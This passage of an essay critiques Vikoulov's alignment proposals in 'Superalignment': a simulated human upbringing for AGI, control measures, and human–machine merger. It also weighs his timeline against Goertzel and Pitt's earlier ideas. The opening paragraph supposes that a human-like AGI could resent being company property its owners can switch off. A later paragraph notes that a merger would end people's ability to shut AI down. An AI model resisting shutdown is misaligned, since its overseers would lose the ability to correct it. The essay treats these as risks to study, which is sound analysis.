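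The upbringing could also make control harder. A system with no wish for freedom might accept being shut down. An AGI that had lived as a human being, with friends, plans and a sense of its own dignity, would leave the simulation and learn that it was company property and that its owners could switch it off. Most people would resent this, and the more human the protocol made the AGI, the more likely it would be to resent it too. Bradley and Saad's second danger also applies, because restrictions that are reasonable for a tool may be mistreatment for a self-aware being.

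Despite this tension, Vikoulov is right to include control. An alignment plan that relied on character alone would provide no safeguard if the character turned out badly. He would do better to drop the suggestion that restraint is a cage and say which restrictions he would impose and what evidence would justify removing them.

### Merge-based alignment

The third approach is to join humans and AI so closely that they no longer have separate interests, described in the summary of *Superalignment* (2026) as "human–machine cognitive integration". Vikoulov had long predicted this merger as the next stage of evolution. In *Superalignment*, he also presents it as a way to make AI safe, which means it would have to be ready by the time AI becomes dangerous.

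Vikoulov puts AGI at 2030 and the Syntellect, the unified mind, at around 2045, so by his own dates AGI would exist for some 15 years without it. In his glossary, he also expects the first successful mind uploads by 2030, but a handful of uploaded volunteers could not protect the other eight billion people, and he expects uploading to reach billions only by mid-century.

Fifteen years is a very long time on his assumptions. He reaches 2045 by supposing that information technology will keep improving exponentially. If the computing power available to AI doubles every *d* years, then over the gap it grows by a factor of

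2^(15/*d*)

If computing power doubled every two years, the machines of 2045 would have about 180 times as much as the first AGIs, or almost 33,000 times as much if it doubled every year. Computing power is only a rough guide to intelligence, and an AI that improved its own design would gain more than these figures show. The trend that is supposed to bring about the merger would also make the machines more powerful while people waited for it.

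An earlier AGI would lengthen the period without protection. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has long given AGI about an even chance of arriving by 2028. He means a "minimal" AGI with roughly the cognitive abilities of a typical person, a lower bar than full AGI. If it arrives in 2028 and the Syntellect still comes in 2045, that period will be 17 years instead of 15.

Brain-computer interfaces are still experimental and show no sign of making up the difference. The implants record from at most a few thousand electrodes, in a brain of about 86 billion neurons, and they mainly carry signals out of the brain. A healthy person who talks to a chatbot already has a faster connection to AI than an implant could offer. AI might speed up the research enormously, but that AI would be the system the merger was meant to make safe.

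Vikoulov could reply that the merger need not include everyone. Perhaps a few hundred people with excellent implants could keep up with the first AGIs and supervise them on behalf of the rest. This would be more realistic than waiting for a planetary mind, but it would still need implants far beyond today's within a few years. It would also give a tiny group enormous power over everyone else, who would have to rely on that group's goodwill.

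The merger proposal also assumes that joining two minds removes the conflict between them, but whether it does depends on what each contributes. If the machine part were thousands of times more capable by the time the two joined, it would do nearly all of the thinking, and the human part might have very little influence. The conflict would then be gone only because hardly anything human was left in the merged mind. To prevent this, the machine part would need to care about the human part before they merged, which is what the first approach is meant to achieve.

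Under his timeline, the upbringing has to succeed by about 2030, control has to hold for the following 15 years in case the upbringing fails, and the merger comes last. The merger could therefore only make permanent a good relationship that already existed. It would also end control, because people whose memories and reasoning ran partly on AI could not shut it down without injuring themselves. People would therefore have to find any hidden fault before the merger.

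### What does he add to earlier proposals?

Much of this framework existed in 2012, when Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt published a list of nine ways to make a friendly outcome more likely. They recommended ethical teaching suited to each stage of an AGI's development. This is also the main idea of the Naturalization Protocol, which adds a simulated life. They also wanted to link AGI tightly to the "Global Brain" of people and computers, an early and looser form of Vikoulov's merger.

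Vikoulov goes further than they do in two ways. He expands staged teaching into one or more complete human lives, and he turns a link between AGI and humanity into a single self-aware mind. The first addition is a specific proposal that researchers could test on simple agents, as Cannell's plan shows, and it is the more valuable of the two. The second would make a failure more serious without making the outcome safer, because people can loosen a link that goes wrong but could hardly withdraw from a mind they had become part of.

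Goertzel and Pitt also addressed the period that Vikoulov's dates leave unprotected. They wanted the early stages of self-improvement to go slowly, with people closely involved, and they wanted AGIs to have stable goals and to live in a community of AGIs that would support one another's good conduct. Slowing the early stages would give the people teaching an AGI time to check their work before it surpassed them. This would help Vikoulov's plan more than either of his own additions, because all three of his approaches need time.

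Vikoulov also promises more than Goertzel and Pitt, who set out to "bias" AGI towards friendliness, which means improving the odds. In his subtitle, he offers to explain how to "ensure" the arrival of a benevolent superintelligence, but nothing in his three approaches supports so strong a word. Goertzel and Pitt suggested that anyone convinced that friendly AI is impossible should want humanity either to avoid building advanced AGI or to fuse with it before the difference in intelligence became too great. Vikoulov places the fusion 15 years after the difference begins to grow.
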